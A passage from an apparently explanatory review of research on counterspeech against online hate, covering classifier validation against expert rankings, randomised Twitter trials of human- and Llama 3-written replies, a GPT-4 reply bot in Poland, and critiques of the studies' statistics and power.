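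For the new test, six language models generated 1,000 replies for each attribute, half with the requested strategy and half without. For stance, the replies were split evenly between the possible stances. Two experts labelled 100 replies per model. Zheng and colleagues then ranked the six models by how well they followed instructions, once according to the classifier and once according to the experts, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ.

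| Attribute | F1 | Agreement with the experts' ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Facts | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Hypocrisy | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Empathy | 0.81 | Positive but not significant |
| Stance | 0.75 | Positive but not significant |

The hypocrisy classifier was the worst at labelling replies but among the better ones at ranking models. The empathy classifier did not rank models reliably, even though it labelled replies as well as the average person.

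This is possible because errors distort a ranking only when they affect some models more than others. Suppose model A shows empathy in 80% of its replies and model B in 60%. A classifier that recognises 70% of the empathetic replies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would give A 58% and B 46%, which is the right order. But if A's empathy is subtle and the classifier recognises only half of A's empathetic replies but 90% of B's, A gets 42% and B gets 58%, which reverses the order.

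Toxicity scores are open to the same kind of error, because false alarms over quoted insults mostly affect models that quote the post.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test relevance, diversity, toxicity or readability, but their method would work for any quality that people can judge. A team would take replies from at least six configurations, have two people rate 100 from each, and compare how the ratings and the scores rank the configurations. It should draw the replies at random, because choosing typical ones hides rare failures. For diversity, people would have to judge sets of replies from one configuration instead of single replies.

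A classifier can pass the test and still make several mistakes in ranking the models. Six models form only 15 pairs, and Zheng and colleagues accept a classifier if the 90% confidence interval for τ lies above zero, which only rules out a ranking no better than chance.

The choice of raters also matters. When Zheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each person's labels, some passed the tests for empathy and stance that the classifier trained on everyone's labels had failed. Most of the personal classifiers ranked a larger set of 15 models in a similar order, but for hypocrisy, the classifiers for two of the people agreed very little.

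### What happened on real accounts

Ratings show how people think a reply would affect someone else. Researchers have to post the reply to learn its actual effect. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* divides studies of effectiveness into experiments, in which researchers send messages they designed, and observational studies of replies that people posted on their own. Observational studies can cover far more conversations, but users who attract a certain kind of reply may already differ from those who don't. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning replies at random.

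In 2021, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. The researchers wrote replies in advance that appealed to empathy, used humour or warned of consequences, and compared them with no reply. Only the appeals to empathy had a consistent effect, and it was small.

In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned four strategies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic Twitter messages. Asking people to take the perspective of a minority reduced both hate speech and its amplification on the platform. This fits the earlier result, since taking someone's perspective is close to empathy.

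Machine-written replies did worse. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 Twitter users who had posted hateful messages in the summer of 2024. They divided these users at random into five groups:

- no reply
- a standard message appealing to empathy
- a standard message warning of consequences
- an appeal to empathy that Llama 3 70B wrote for the particular post
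- a warning that Llama 3 70B wrote for the particular post

The standard messages came from a list of five for each strategy. Human-run accounts with neutral names posted all the replies. The researchers had set up these accounts at least three months earlier and filled them with harmless posts about things like sunsets, so that they would look natural. Over the next two weeks, the researchers checked whether each user had deleted the original post, how many hateful posts the user wrote, and whether the toxicity of the user's posts had changed.

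The standard warning significantly reduced hate speech. The replies written by Llama 3 didn't, and they may have had a harmful effect, which Cima and colleagues describe as an increase in toxicity. In a separate survey of 500 people, though, participants were equally likely to recognise the model's messages and the human ones as warnings.

The trial can't separate the effect of tailoring a reply to the post from that of machine writing, because the tailored replies all came from a model and the standard ones all came from people. It therefore doesn't show that tailoring itself is harmful. Testing that would have required tailored replies written by people, or standard ones written by a model. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may recognise a tailored reply as the work of a language model and feel deceived. If so, the artificial tone could make replies much less effective in real use,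 even though it didn't lower the untuned models' ratings.

The trial doesn't directly contradict the crowd experiment, because Llama 3 received only the hateful post, whereas the configurations that raters liked best also received earlier messages and, in one case, the author's other posts. Nobody has tested those configurations on real users. Still, raters gave high marks to polite, machine-written replies of roughly the kind that failed on Twitter, which is a good reason not to treat perceived persuasiveness as evidence that a reply persuades.

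### An effect on the audience

Counterspeech may also work on people who only read the exchange. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Poland by having GPT-4 answer posts that attacked Ukrainian refugees. The program gave the model the three most relevant articles from a collection of 23 that the researchers had verified, and limited replies to 200 characters. People checked all 1,282 replies before they went out and rejected 406, most often because the original post wasn't hateful after all.

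The bot answered 753 posts and left 729 others unanswered for comparison. Podolak and colleagues measured engagement as new likes divided by new views over about six days.

| Posts | Change in likes per view | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts with at least 10 new views | −23% | 0.027 |
| Original posts with at least 100 new views | −8% | 0.279 |
| Replies to other posts, at least 10 new views | +8% | 0.775 |
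| Replies to other posts, at least 100 new views | −16% | 0.148 |

Only the 23% fall is statistically significant, and the evidence for it is fragile. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which check only for a fall. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value from 0.027 to 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the four sets of posts tested would raise it further.

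Podolak and colleagues also give a much lower p-value of 0.003 for this result, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the posts without a reply. This p-value is too small because they compared the samples with a fixed average for the posts that the bot answered, ignoring the uncertainty in that average. The fall was also much smaller among the posts that more people saw, where it would have mattered most.

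Original posts that the bot answered received more replies per view (0.0081 compared with 0.0032). This could mean that other users felt encouraged to object or that the bot started more arguments, and the reply count doesn't show which.

### The missing link to the four scores

These trials produced different results about which strategy works. Empathy helped in 2021, while the standard warning worked in 2024. Chung and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their review of earlier research, with less hate after counterspeech in some studies and more in others. They conclude that the result depends on who speaks, which group is under attack and what the researchers measure, and they ask researchers to agree on a common set of outcomes. A reply could improve one measure, such as deleted posts, later hate speech or likes per view, without affecting the others.

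None of the trials tested a fine-tuned model, and none changed one of the four scores while keeping the rest of the reply the same. This is how close they came:

| Score | Nearest evidence from a trial | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Bär and colleagues compared tailored replies with standard ones, and the tailored ones did worse | A model wrote all the tailored replies |
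| Diversity | The same comparison, since five standard messages repeat more than thousands of possible tailored ones | Each user received only one reply |
| Toxicity | Bär and colleagues measured the toxicity of users' later posts | They didn't vary the toxicity of the replies |
| Readability | None | Podolak and colleagues limited the length of every reply, but didn't compare easier and harder ones |

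In the trial by Bär and colleagues, the same few sentences, sent to hundreds of people regardless of what they had written, worked better than replies written for each post. This suggests that more relevant and more varied replies are not necessarily more effective.

Detecting the effect of a single score would take a large trial. Each group in the Twitter experiment had about 530 users. By the standard formula, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1, which would still be worthwhile on a large platform, would take about 1,570 users in each group.

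Readability would be the easiest score to start with. Researchers could write two versions of the same argument, one in short everyday words and one in longer words, and assign them to users at random. A trial of toxicity would be harder to justify, because half the users would have to receive the ruder version.
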